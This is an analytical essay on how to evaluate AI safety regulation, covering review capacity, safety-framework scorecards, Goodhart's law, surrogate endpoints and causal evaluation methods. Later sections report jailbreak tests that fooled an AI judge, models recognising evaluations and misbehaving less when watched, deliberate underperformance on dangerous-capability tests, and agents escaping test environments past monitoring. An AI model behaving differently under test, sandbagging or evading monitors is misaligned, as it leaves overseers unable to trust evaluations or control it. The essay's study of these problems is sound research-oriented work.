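Faster reviews can save lives by getting good drugs to patients sooner. In *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA* (2008), Philipson, Berndt and colleagues used drug sales, review times and withdrawals to estimate the value of the user-fee laws. They put the gain at $14 billion to $31 billion, shared between drug companies and consumers, and the health benefit at the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. They estimated that unsafe drugs caused the loss of at most about 56,000 years of life. They called this an extreme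 upper bound because they had attributed every withdrawal to the laws and assumed that the withdrawn drugs had helped nobody. In a related paper, Philipson and Sun put the gain at $18 billion to $31 billion and the cost of reduced safety at $16.6 billion or less.

These results are compatible with Carpenter's. Philipson's team compared reviews under the deadlines with slower reviews, while Carpenter's compared drugs approved at different times under the deadlines. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that the laws could have saved lives overall and still led the FDA to rush some decisions. If so, the agency should keep the faster average review time and address the rushed decisions. Cohen and colleagues suggest spreading approvals more evenly over the year, or reviewing some drugs from busy periods again before final approval.

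The upper bound on harm is less reliable than it sounds, though, because it relied on voluntary reports to the FDA. Those reports implied 1,349 deaths from Vioxx, a painkiller sold from 1999 to 2004. Graham and colleagues (2005) studied patients in a large Californian health plan and estimated that Vioxx had caused 88,000 to 140,000 heart attacks across the country, 44% of them fatal. Even the lower figure implies about 38,700 deaths. At 16.2 years of life lost per death, that is roughly 627,000 years, twice the highest estimate of the years gained from faster reviews.

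An FDA official dismissed those deaths as the product of a mathematical model. It is also unclear whether a slower review would have kept Vioxx off the market. If there was a 22% chance that it would have, the expected loss from Vioxx equals the lowest estimate of the gain from faster reviews. At 49%, it equals the highest. Similarly, if an AI regulator speeds up its reviews, missing one serious danger could outweigh the benefit of years of earlier releases.

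### Who can test AI models

AI regulators have no comparable record of approvals and later harm, and they have few reviewers. Gailmard, Spence and colleagues report in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* that the US AI Safety Institute had a budget of $10 million for 2024, while Amazon alone had invested $4 billion in Anthropic. One year's budget for a testing body is not directly comparable with an investment in a whole company, but the institute and Anthropic compete for some of the same specialists. Regulators also need staff and equipment before they can begin licensing or auditing.

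A government can satisfy a requirement on paper without adding any capacity. Gailmard and colleagues describe how, when an American executive order required agencies to appoint chief AI officers, many gave the title to officials who already had large jobs, such as chief information officer. Anyone judging the order by the number of appointments would have counted each of these as a success.

An agency with 12 evaluators who each work 50 weeks a year has 600 evaluator-weeks to spend. It can do 100 reviews of six evaluator-weeks each, or 50 reviews of 12. If developers release 200 models and the agency reviews them all, each gets three. The agency could then report that it had doubled its output from 100 reviews to 200 with the same staff, although its tests would probably detect fewer faults.

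The number of models tested means little unless we also know how much time and access the testers had. A week of testing before launch and three months of testing each add one to the total. A test with the safeguards off, like the UK AI Security Institute's test of GPT-6 Astra, also adds one, although it measures something different from a test with them on. A useful register would give the working time spent on each model, the testers' tools and access, and whether they finished before release.

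Governments also need evaluators whom people trust. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some White House officials and AI executives consider the existing testing groups too close to the leading companies. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR, which carried out an investigation, replied that Christiano joined the board after the investigation had finished and that METR takes no money from frontier developers. AI companies and safety officials say that the research community has always been small and that people from the leading developers are well qualified to judge what models can do.

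Both sides have a point. In the missed-models calculation, suppose the government barred half of its evaluators because of their ties to developers, leaving enough staff for only 25 thorough reviews. If those reviews included five of the ten dangerous models, the agency would miss an average of 5.5 dangerous models, up from 2.8 before the ban. The ban would reduce the number missed only if the full team's ties had lowered its detection rate from 90% to below about 56%. Disclosing the ties and having a second team repeat a sample of reviews would probably take away less review capacity than a ban.

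Commercial firms could add capacity. Booz Allen, a defence and technology contractor, already evaluates AI systems for clients. Its head of AI, Eric Syphard, told Curi that many existing evaluations concentrate on performance and don't measure risks such as how often a model creates software vulnerabilities. His firm has a commercial interest in this criticism, but it is plausible, since some tests grew out of efforts to market new models. A review that relied on a performance test would count towards throughput without detecting any of these vulnerabilities.

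### What an audit count would record

If a law requires one audit a year from each large developer, the number of audits is almost fixed in advance. An increase from eight audits one year to ten the next shows only that two more companies came under the law. The definitions in the Illinois, New York and California laws are nearly identical, so officials could at least compare how many developers each state covers. To judge the audits, they would also need to know what the auditors checked and found, and what the developers fixed.

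California's law produces published safety frameworks, incident reports and fines, all of which can be counted. A framework is a company's policy for identifying and controlling catastrophic risks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, note that a developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, but that it remains unclear what counts as a violation.

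Counting violations could reward vague promises. Suppose one developer promises to withhold any model that completes more than 5% of a set of dangerous tasks, and releases one that completes 6%. Another promises to take "appropriate" steps and releases a model that completes 30%. An auditor would record one violation by the first developer and might record none by the second. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" even for major decisions like pausing development.

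### Grading companies' promises

Scorecards grade the content of documents rather than just counting them. Stelling and colleagues, most of whom work at the nonprofit SaferAI, graded the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best practices found among the 12 would score 54%.

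| Area | Median score | Score with the best practice from every company |
|---|---|---|
| Governance, such as audits and board oversight | 20% | 75% |
| Treatment of risks, such as safeguards | 21% | 54% |
| Identification of risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysis and evaluation of risks | 17% | 39% |

The last column makes it harder for a company to call a commitment impractical, since at least one competitor has already made it. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, so an outsider can't check the remaining risk against the company's own limit. Seven of the 12 scored zero on internal audit. Grading the companies again could show when one weakens its promises, which the team found had sometimes happened without a clear explanation.

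The scores record whether a company's framework contains a commitment, not how good the commitment is or how dangerous the company's models are. Stelling and colleagues also warn that companies may not do what they have written. Cohere scored low, but its models are probably small enough to fall below California's compute threshold. A company with a thin framework and a weak model could easily leave less residual risk than one with a detailed framework and a very capable model.

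Stelling and colleagues describe an edition of the AI Safety Index, from the advocacy group Future of Life Institute, that has 33 indicators in six areas and covers safety practices beyond companies' written frameworks. Evidence of what a company does is a closer proxy for harm than what it promises. But a single grade across six areas can still rise because a company publishes more, even if its safeguards stay the same.

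### Grading countries' laws

*An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S et al., 2026) applies a similar approach to governments. It covers seven countries and the EU, and treats each one's laws, institutions, funding and voluntary guidance as a package. Graders judge whether the package addresses serious risks, whether institutions are ready to carry it out, and what protection it gives people affected by AI. They tie each score to a specific provision, so readers can check it against the text. They assess public benefit and innovation separately.

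This helps find gaps in the law and avoids judging a country by its best-known statute. But it can't show which country is safer, and Prabhakar and colleagues say they don't estimate enforcement success or policy outcomes. In the earlier example, the quick and thorough plans could get the same score for a legal duty to review models, although one misses more than twice as many dangerous models as the other.

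The company grades don't fill that gap either. Stelling and colleagues compare companies with each other and with practices from other industries, without measuring the harm that the companies' models cause. A high score might predict less harm, but neither project tests whether it does.

Such a test would need incident data that most countries don't yet collect. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) uses public information to assess the readiness of 24 countries on 22 indicators, and cautions against reading the results as a ranking. Fewer than 30% of the countries (at most seven) had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. In the rest, a researcher comparing scores with harm would have to rely largely on news reports or companies' voluntary disclosures.

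## Testing whether a proxy tracks harm

Nobody has yet shown that a company with a higher safety grade causes less harm. Most figures that an AI regulator can get quickly, such as a filter's block rate or the number of reviews completed, are also unproven as measures of harm. Evaluators will use these proxies anyway, but they can work out how a proxy is likely to fail and test it before a government relies on it.

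The best-known warning about proxies is Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical patterns tend to break down once someone uses them for control. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, quote the popular version: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". They prove that pushing up a measure can still help if very large gaps between the measure and the goal are rare enough, but that pushing hard can be useless or harmful if such gaps are more common. Suppose auditors' scores are usually within a few points of the truth, but a handful of firms forge their records and score 100. A regulator who rewards only the highest scorers will mostly reward forgers.

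### Four ways a proxy can fail

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, separate four problems that people often lump together: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

Regressional Goodhart occurs because a score reflects both real safety and random error, so selecting the highest scores also selects for luck. Suppose an agency exempts the developers who score best on a safety test from inspection. The average score is 60, one developer scores 90, and half of the variation in scores between developers is due to luck.

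Expected true safety = 60 + 0.5 × (90 − 60) = 75

*Embedded Agency* (2019) says this form seems the easiest to beat, because an evaluator who knows how noisy the test is can apply the discount. The agency will still exempt some firms that were merely lucky.

In extremal Goodhart, the relationship between a proxy and harm holds over the usual range and fails outside it. A regulator might find that products with five warnings injure fewer people than products with none, and then require fifty warnings, which is so many that nobody would read them. Training compute also became a worse guide to capability when developers switched to new training methods.

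Causal Goodhart happens when a regulator changes a proxy without changing whatever made it track harm. Suppose firms with a chief safety officer have fewer accidents because careful firms tend to appoint one. A law requiring every firm to appoint a safety officer will then add many officers but may not reduce accidents.

In the adversarial form, someone works against the measure. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected the official American emissions test and turned the pollution controls fully on only during the test. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, according to the EPA. Regulators can also cause the problem by rewarding the proxy, as when the FDA's deadlines produced a rush of approvals.

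*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that "adversarial" is too broad to be very useful, and that the regressional form doesn't seem to be what Goodhart's original law was about. Both objections are reasonable, but the distinctions help when choosing a remedy. For example, testing more cars would have reduced the effect of luck on the emissions results, but it wouldn't have exposed Volkswagen's cheating.

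### Effort moves towards the measure

A proxy can measure one task accurately and still do damage by drawing effort away from others. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed this in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), which models an employer who can measure some parts of a job much better than others. If the tasks compete for a worker's time, a strong reward for the measurable task reduces effort on the rest. The employer may then do better with a weaker reward or even a fixed wage. For example, a school that pays teachers for test scores may get less teaching of whatever the tests leave out.

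Suppose a developer has ten safety staff. Some work on preventing jailbreaks, which the regulator measures, and the others protect the model's weights from theft, which the regulator doesn't measure. The expected harm from each danger is $100 million divided by the number of people working on it.

| | Five people on each | Nine on jailbreaks, one on theft |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harm from jailbreaks | $20m | $11m |
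| Expected harm from theft | $20m | $100m |
| Total | $40m | $111m |

After the move, the regulator would accurately report a 44% fall in harm from jailbreaks, even though total harm had nearly tripled.

A proxy can look good even when the danger it doesn't measure is large. BP's refinery at Texas City had a low rate of personal injuries before 23 March 2005, when an explosion killed 15 workers and injured 180 other people. Operators had overfilled a tower while restarting a unit, and flammable liquid overflowed into a drum that vented straight into the air. The US Chemical Safety Board found that the low injury rate had given managers a misleading picture of process safety, the control of fires, explosions and toxic releases.

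Injury rates mostly reflect common accidents such as falls and cuts. A refinery can reduce these with handrails and gloves without fixing a faulty gauge on a tower. An AI developer could similarly reduce the number of offensive replies, which users complain about often, without making it harder for an agent to break out of a test environment.

### How medicine tests a substitute

Medical researchers have the same problem with surrogate endpoints, measurements such as blood pressure or tumour size that stand in for illness or death. A trial that waits for deaths can take years, so a good surrogate saves time, but people can die if researchers rely on a bad one.

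In the 1980s, doctors knew that heart-attack survivors with frequent irregular heartbeats were more likely to die. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppressed those heartbeats, and doctors prescribed them in the hope of saving lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether the drugs did so. Its researchers first checked that a drug suppressed each patient's irregular heartbeats, then randomly assigned the patients to a drug or a placebo. Echt and colleagues (1991) reported the results after an average of ten months of follow-up.

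| | Drug | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 755 | 743 |
| Deaths | 63 | 26 |
| Share who died | 8.3% | 3.5% |
| Deaths from irregular heart rhythms | 43 | 16 |

The drugs reduced irregular heartbeats, the surrogate, but more than doubled the death rate. Researchers who measured only heartbeats would have judged the drugs a success. Irregular heartbeats did predict death, but the drugs also affected the heart in other ways and could apparently trigger the lethal rhythms they were supposed to prevent.

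The statistician Ross Prentice had proposed a standard for surrogates in 1989. A test of whether a treatment affects the surrogate should also be a valid test of whether it affects the true outcome. His main condition is that once we know a patient's surrogate result, knowing which treatment the patient had tells us nothing more about the outcome. If *Z* is the treatment, *S* the surrogate and *T* the true outcome:

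P(*T* | *S*, *Z*) = P(*T* | *S*)

The surrogate must also predict the outcome, and the treatment must affect both. The irregular heartbeats in CAST failed the main condition because the drugs changed the risk of death through a mechanism that the heartbeats didn't capture.

For an AI regulator, *Z* is the regime, *S* is the proxy and *T* is the harm. In an invented example, 100 firms have equal exposure, and an audit grades each firm's safety as high or low.

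| | Without the regime | With the regime |
|---|---|---|
| Firms with a high grade | 50 | 90 |
| Incidents per million uses, high grade | 2 | 4.7 |
| Incidents per million uses, low grade | 8 | 8 |
| Incidents per million uses, all firms | 5 | 5 |

Under the regime, 40 firms raised their grades by improving their paperwork but caused as much harm as before. Firms with high grades now average 4.7 incidents instead of 2, which violates Prentice's condition. If they still averaged 2, the overall average would have fallen to 2.6. An evaluator who checked only whether grades correlate with incidents would still approve the proxy, because firms with high grades continue to have fewer incidents than firms with low ones.

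Few proxies are likely to meet this condition exactly, so medical statisticians also compare many trials to see whether treatments with larger effects on the surrogate have larger effects on the outcome. AI regulators could eventually do the same across states or industries, but too few regulatory regimes have good harm data yet.

### Full compliance and a less safe product

The share of firms that comply with a safety standard may not track safety, even though it seems like a natural proxy. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) presents a mathematical model of AI regulation in which every firm complies and the product can still become less safe. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published the study in July 2026, according to *Weak AI Regulation Is Worse Than No Regulation, Researchers Claim* (Yildirim, 2026).

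Two firms build a product in turn. A developer makes a general-purpose model and gives it some level of safety. A downstream firm then adapts the model, for instance into a medical chatbot, and can add more safety. Buyers pay more for a safer product, and the firms share the revenue. In a simple case, revenue equals the product's total safety, the firms split it equally, and each firm's cost is the square of the safety it adds. If the developer adds *g* and the downstream firm adds *d*:

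Developer's profit = ½(*g* + *d*) − *g*²

Downstream firm's profit = ½(*g* + *d*) − *d*²

Without regulation, each firm does best by adding 0.25, so the product's safety is 0.50. Suppose a law requires only the downstream firm to ensure that the product's safety is at least 0.49. The developer can choose to add nothing, because the downstream firm must then supply the whole 0.49. The downstream firm's profit falls almost to zero, but it stays in the market because it would earn nothing by leaving. The developer earns more than before, since it still gets half the revenue and has no safety costs.

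This would not have worked without the law. If the developer had added nothing, the downstream firm would still have added only 0.25, and the developer's profit would have fallen from 0.1875 to 0.125.

| | No rule | Downstream minimum of 0.49 | Downstream minimum of 0.38 | Minimum of 0.5 for the developer and 1 for the product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety the developer adds | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
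| Safety the downstream firm adds | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| Product's safety | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.38 | 1.00 |
| Total spent on safety | 0.125 | 0.240 | 0.144 | 0.500 |
| Developer's profit | 0.188 | 0.245 | 0.190 | 0.250 |
| Downstream firm's profit | 0.188 | 0.005 | 0.046 | 0.250 |

With these numbers, any downstream minimum between 0.375 and 0.50 makes the product less safe. Below 0.375, the developer earns more by continuing as before, so the rule changes nothing. At 0.50 or above, a product that meets the rule is at least as safe as before. Laufer and colleagues prove that a harmful range exists for any division of the revenue that gives both firms a share. In their own worked example, where the firms also bargain over the division, safety again falls to 0.49. The developer takes about 88% of the revenue, and the downstream firm makes no profit.

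Under the 0.49 minimum, a regulator would see perfect compliance and total safety spending would nearly double, so both proxies would suggest success. The last column of the table shows why it matters where the rule applies. With a minimum for each firm, safety doubles and both firms earn more than they did without regulation. Each firm wanted the other to invest more but couldn't rely on a promise to do so, and the law makes that promise binding.

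The result assumes that both firms know the rule and each other's costs, that nobody breaks the law, and that safety is a single quantity. It also assumes that the downstream firm can supply whatever safety the developer leaves out, which seems plausible for a chatbot's tone but much less so for protecting a model's weights from theft. The developer must also be investing in safety voluntarily, or it has nothing to cut. The result therefore has little bearing on harms to outsiders that buyers won't pay to prevent.

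Laufer and colleagues also simulated nearly 50,000 cases in which firms invest in both performance and safety, and again found that weak rules aimed mainly at the downstream firm could backfire. But they have no data on real firms, so they can't say how often this happens. The headline of Yildirim's article is also broader than the result, which concerns certain weak rules that target only downstream firms. An evaluator can check for backfiring by testing the safety of general-purpose models before and after a downstream rule takes effect. If their safety falls while downstream compliance rises, the regulator should stop treating compliance as a sign of safety.

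### A 40% failure rate with no usable harm

Even a direct test of a safeguard can measure the wrong thing. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (Riegler, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) reports 225 automated attempts to get harmful help from each of two older models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. The attempts covered explosives, a phishing email and breaking into a computer. As is common in such tests, another AI model judged whether each attempt had succeeded. One researcher then read every answer the judge had counted as a success and looked for specific steps someone could use to cause harm.

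| | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 225 | 225 |
| Successful, according to the AI judge | 60.9% | 40.0% |
| Usable harmful content, according to the researcher | 45.8% | 0% |

The judge often scored Claude's carefully organised refusals as successful attacks. A buyer who rejected any model with a failure rate above 30% would have rejected both models, without learning that one had given usable help in nearly half the attempts and the other in none.

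The test also had a Goodhart problem, because the attacking software kept and varied the prompts that the judge scored highest. Claude's apparent failure rate rose from 6.7% to 46.7% over the run as the software found prompts that fooled the judge, but the researcher found no usable harmful content at any point.

The zero is less certain than the gap between the models. Only one person read the answers, once, and kept no record of the individual decisions. Riegler and colleagues therefore had three AI graders score the answers with a published rubric that is stricter than the original judge but gives credit for partial help. Two graders scored every answer. One rated 42.7% of GPT-4o's answers and 11.6% of Claude's as harmful, and the other rated 44.0% and 4.9% as harmful. The third declined to score 51 answers, mostly GPT-4o's, and rated 13.6% of GPT-4o's remaining answers and 1.9% of Claude's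 as harmful.

The researcher also didn't read the answers that the judge scored as failures, some of which could have been harmful. Even zero successes in 225 independent attempts would rule out only success rates above about 1.3%, and these attempts were not independent. Usable instructions are themselves a proxy for harm, since nobody measured whether a criminal could have carried them out.

Such tests can also make a model look safer than it is. Riegler and colleagues cite research on small models that looked safe in simple tests but failed against attacks designed for them. A regulator therefore can't correct the results by subtracting a standard amount from every failure rate, and someone has to read a sample of each model's answers.

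### Models that recognise a test

A language model may be able to recognise a test from the wording of a task, without the special software Volkswagen had to write. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) tested whether models could tell test transcripts from records of real use. Given one of each, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the test as more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with about 92% for the human comparison group.

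Test results can mislead if a model recognises the test and behaves differently. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, trained OpenAI's o3 model not to break rules covertly. The rate of covert rule-breaking in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained model also mentioned more often that it might be in a test, and further experiments showed that this awareness reduced covert behaviour. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear in real use.

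Anthropic reported something similar in its system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025). The model wrote that it suspected a test in about 13% of transcripts from one set of automated checks. When researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with that suspicion, the model misbehaved more often in some cases. Newer models have replaced both models, so the percentages may not apply today, but later models are unlikely to be worse at spotting an artificial task.

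Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of the tasks it believes are real and never when it suspects a test. If it recognises half of the tests, its measured rate of misbehaviour is 5%. If the next version recognises 90% of them, the measured rate falls to 1%. A regulator would see an 80% improvement, although both versions misbehave in 10% of real tasks.

Tests can also overstate risk, because a model that thinks nothing is real may take risks it would otherwise avoid. Research cited by Riegler and colleagues has shown that a model can deliberately do badly in tests of dangerous abilities. Developers should therefore report how often a model seems to recognise a test, and compare its behaviour when it does and when it doesn't. A model may not mention its suspicions, though, so evaluators also need to examine a sample of real use, with protections for users' privacy.

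### A procedure for testing a proxy

A regulator that wants to judge developers by the share of dangerous requests their filters block should first write down how a higher block rate is supposed to reduce harm. For that to happen, the filter must stop a request, the attacker must not get the same help elsewhere, and an attack that would have succeeded must then fail or never start. Each step needs its own evidence, and a test of the filter supports only the first.

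The next task is to look for routes to harm that the filter can't affect. An attacker might steal the model's weights, use another company's model, or split a dangerous request into harmless-looking parts. In another experiment, Riegler and colleagues built software around a very small AI model and used it to find all nine security flaws they had planted in a program. When they removed the hand-built parts, the model triggered none of the flaws, so a regulator that tested only the model would have missed nearly all of the danger.

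Past incidents can show how much these other routes matter. If only 10 of 40 recorded attacks involved a request the filter could have checked, even a perfect filter would not have stopped the other 30.

The regulator should then check whether harm is lower at developers with higher block rates. This comparison might show only that careful companies have good filters and also do many other things well, so the regulator should also check whether incidents per million conversations fall at the same company after its block rate rises. If they do at most companies, the proxy has some support, although something else could have changed at the same time.

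Comparing developers takes more of them than there are. For an 80% chance of detecting a moderately strong correlation of 0.5, with the usual 5% test, the number needed is about:

(2.8 ÷ artanh 0.5)² + 3 ≈ 29

With the 12 companies that Stelling and colleagues graded, the regulator could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.73 or higher. Comparing individual products or quarters would help, but those observations are not fully independent, because one company's products often share safeguards.

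The regulator should also choose what to examine at random and without notice. A developer that chooses which conversations to submit can pick ones that show no problems. Suppose a developer switches off its monitoring on 5% of days to save money. An announced inspection will probably find nothing wrong, but an inspector who asks for the records of 30 random days has a 79% chance of finding at least one day when monitoring was off.

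The regulator should keep some of its test requests secret, though it can publish the kinds of request it will test, along with examples. If a filter blocks 95% of the published requests but only 70% of secret requests of the same kind, the developer has probably tuned it to the published set. With 200 secret requests, the margin of error on the 70% figure is about six points either way, so chance would not explain the gap. As in an ordinary exam, developers would know the standard but not the questions. They could fairly complain if the standard itself were secret. The regulator can publish each secret set after retiring it, so that outsiders can check whether the set was fair.

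Finally, the regulator should decide in advance when it will stop using the proxy. By the time the evidence turns bad, officials may have announced targets and companies may have spent money to meet them, so everyone involved will have a reason to explain the evidence away. An invented rule might read:

> The agency will stop using the block rate as a main measure if the secret score is more than ten points below the published score in two consecutive half-years. It will also stop if, by the end of 2030, developers that raised their block rates have not had fewer incidents per million conversations. If there are too few incidents to tell, the agency will describe the block rate as untested. An outside panel will decide whether these conditions are met.

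In CAST, an independent board similarly monitored deaths during the trial, and the researchers stopped giving patients the two drugs in 1989, well before the planned end.

### Catastrophes that have never happened

Much of this procedure requires a record of harm, which doesn't exist for the worst AI disasters. Several participants in a workshop of American regulators and researchers pointed out that regulators have to predict performance on rare catastrophes because nobody can measure it directly (Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead, *Performance-Based Regulation*, 2004). Nobody can apply Prentice's condition either when the true outcome has never occurred.

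The regulator can still gather data on the earlier steps that lead to a disaster. At Texas City, the Chemical Safety Board found eight earlier serious releases of flammable material from the same vent, and liquid had risen too high in the tower during most previous start-ups. If managers had tracked those events, they would have had data on the danger long before anyone died. For AI, the equivalents are near misses, such as escapes from test environments. Regulators can also stage drills, with planted faults or simulated attacks, to learn how often each safeguard works.

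Suppose agents try to escape 20 times a year and monitoring stops 95% of the attempts, which leaves one escape a year. Nobody knows whether one escape in 100 or one in 10,000 would lead to a catastrophe. Either way, if better monitoring stops 99% of attempts, the risk falls by four-fifths. The regulator can measure that improvement without having seen a catastrophe.

This assumes that the escapes that monitoring still misses are no more dangerous than the ones it now catches. They might well be worse, because an agent capable enough to get past better monitoring may also be able to do more damage.

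As with counts of reviews, bad results are more informative than good ones. If monitoring misses half of the staged escapes, the regulator has good reason to demand changes immediately. Catching all of them shows only that one safeguard works against known escape methods, which isn't enough to justify removing another safeguard.

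## Finding out whether the regime caused the change

A regulator can't tell whether its rules made a difference from a measure of harm alone, even a good one. Harm may fall because criminals lose interest in a technique, or stay level because the rules are offsetting the added danger from more capable models. To judge the rules' effect, an evaluator has to estimate how much harm would have occurred without them.

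### A success that looks like a failure

Suppose, with invented figures, that the inherent risk from AI in one country doubles from $100 million to $200 million of expected harm a year as models improve. A safety regime begins between the two measurements and removes half of the risk.

| | Before | After, without the regime | After, with the regime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inherent risk | 100 | 200 | 200 |
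| Share that safeguards remove | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Residual risk | 100 | 200 | 100 |

Suppose residual risk is 100 both before and after the regime becomes law, but would have been 200 without it. The regime averted 100, even though the country is no safer than before. A before-and-after comparison misses this effect because it finds no change.

That answer assumes that developers would have added no safeguards voluntarily. If they would have removed 30% of the risk anyway, the risk without the regime would have been 140, and the regime averted only 40. The same two measurements can therefore fit very different effects of the regime.

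A regime can also get credit it doesn't deserve. If inherent risk had fallen from 100 to 50 because banks fixed a flaw that fraudsters relied on, a regime that had no effect would seem to have halved the harm.

### What else changed in 2026

SB 53, California's frontier-AI law, took effect in January 2026. Comparing 2025 with 2026 would isolate its effect only if nothing else that affects AI safety had changed.

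A great deal changed between June and October. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) describes a presidential order in June that set up a framework giving the government access to new models for up to 30 days before release. In the following weeks, an export-control order shut down Anthropic's frontier models for 19 days, and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a restricted group for two weeks. By October, several leading companies had joined the White House in a voluntary commitment, which *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) describes as a path towards self-regulation.

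California's own regime changed too. In September the state passed two laws on AI auditors, and the governor then moved some of their deadlines forward by about a year, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*.

Lawsuits can also change behaviour. The National Academies count liability as a kind of regulation, because the threat of paying for an accident can lead firms to take the same precautions a safety rule would require. California sued OpenAI in November over the attack on Hugging Face. If OpenAI's test environments are more secure in 2027, the reason could be SB 53, the lawsuit or the attack itself. The company says it strengthened its controls in response to the attack, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

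Governments often tighten rules after an unusually bad year. If a country averages 20 serious incidents a year and passes a law after a year with 30, the number will probably fall the next year even if the law does nothing.

In interviews for the Food Standards Agency's *Good Practice Regulatory Change*, British regulators said that outside changes in fast-moving sectors such as technology made it hard to tell whether their own regulatory changes had worked. Few mentioned setting up a formal evaluation at the start.

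### Comparing places with and without the rules

Difference-in-differences uses a comparison group to estimate what would have happened without the regime. The evaluator measures the change where the regime applies and subtracts the change where it doesn't.

Effect = (covered after − covered before) − (uncovered after − uncovered before)

In the example above, suppose a neighbouring country has no regime and its harm rises from 100 to 200.

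Effect = (100 − 100) − (200 − 100) = −100

This answer is right only if the two countries would have followed the same trend without the regime. The evaluator also has to decide whether "the same trend" means a change of the same amount or the same percentage. If the neighbour is smaller and its harm doubles from 50 to 100, the formula gives −50. But if the first country's harm would also have doubled without the regime, from 100 to 200, the true effect is −100. Several years of data from before the regime can show which version fits better.

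Where no single place is a good match, an evaluator can build a synthetic control, which is a weighted average of several places the rules don't cover. The weights are set so that the average follows the covered place's history as closely as possible until the rules start. *Synthetic Control Methods for Comparative Case Studies* (Abadie, Diamond and Hainmueller, 2010) used this method to evaluate California's 1988 tobacco-control programme. It combined cigarette sales from five other states into a "synthetic California". By 2000, annual sales in California were about 26 packs per person lower than in the synthetic version.

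That study had 38 possible comparison states and nearly two decades of earlier sales figures. Frontier AI has only a few developers, and their models change so much that incident rates from three years ago are weak evidence about today's. The developers most like OpenAI are also subject to the same laws.

### Three state laws for the same few companies

California, New York and Illinois are bringing in similar laws at different times, which looks like a good opportunity for a difference-in-differences study. The dates below come from Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* and the National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*.

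| State | Start | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| California | January 2026 | Publish safety frameworks; report critical incidents |
| New York | January 2027 | Publish safety protocols; report incidents |
| Illinois | January 2027 | File ownership details; make no false statements about catastrophic risk |
| Illinois | January 2028 | Publish safety frameworks; report incidents; undergo annual independent audits |

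New York and Illinois would probably not work as the comparison group for 2026. Crowell & Moring point out that each law applies to any developer whose models are accessible to people in the state, which in effect means every major frontier developer in the world.

Suppose a developer improves its monitoring because of California's law. It runs one system for the whole country, so incidents per million conversations fall from 10 to 6 in all three states.

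Effect = (6 − 10) − (6 − 10) = 0

The law caused a 40% fall, and the method finds nothing.

The example is simplified, but companies seem to be adopting common practices. On the day Illinois's House of Representatives passed its bill, OpenAI released a governance framework designed to fit all three laws. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* describes the laws as apparently coordinated. All three also let developers meet some duties by following equivalent federal standards, according to Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026). This alignment saves companies from duplicating work, but it leaves evaluators with almost no untreated group.

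OpenAI's framework also appeared more than a year and a half before most of Illinois's duties begin. If an evaluator used late 2027 as the "before" period for Illinois, the baseline would already include any improvements companies had made in anticipation of the law, so the evaluation would not credit the law for them.

Smaller developers are outside most of these rules, but they make a poor comparison group because they have different models and customers. The audit requirement distinguishes Illinois from the other two states, but it will reach all the large developers at the same time, which leaves only a before-and-after comparison.

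The method is more promising for AI that makes decisions about people in a particular place. Colorado, for example, has a law on AI in areas such as employment, housing and credit. An evaluator could compare rejected job applicants there with those in similar states, as long as employers haven't adopted the same changes everywhere.

### Assigning audits at random

California's new auditor laws don't require developers to get an audit. If audited developers have fewer incidents, the reason could be that careful developers are more likely to volunteer. An agency can avoid this problem by choosing at random which developers to audit.

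California's workplace safety agency has chosen some workplaces at random for inspection. In *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson (2012) compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones that the agency could have inspected but didn't. Inspections reduced injury rates by 9.4% and the cost of injuries by 26%.

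Who chooses the auditor also matters. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories hired and paid their own pollution auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment that assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories they audited cut their pollution. The experiment made these changes together, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from random assignment.

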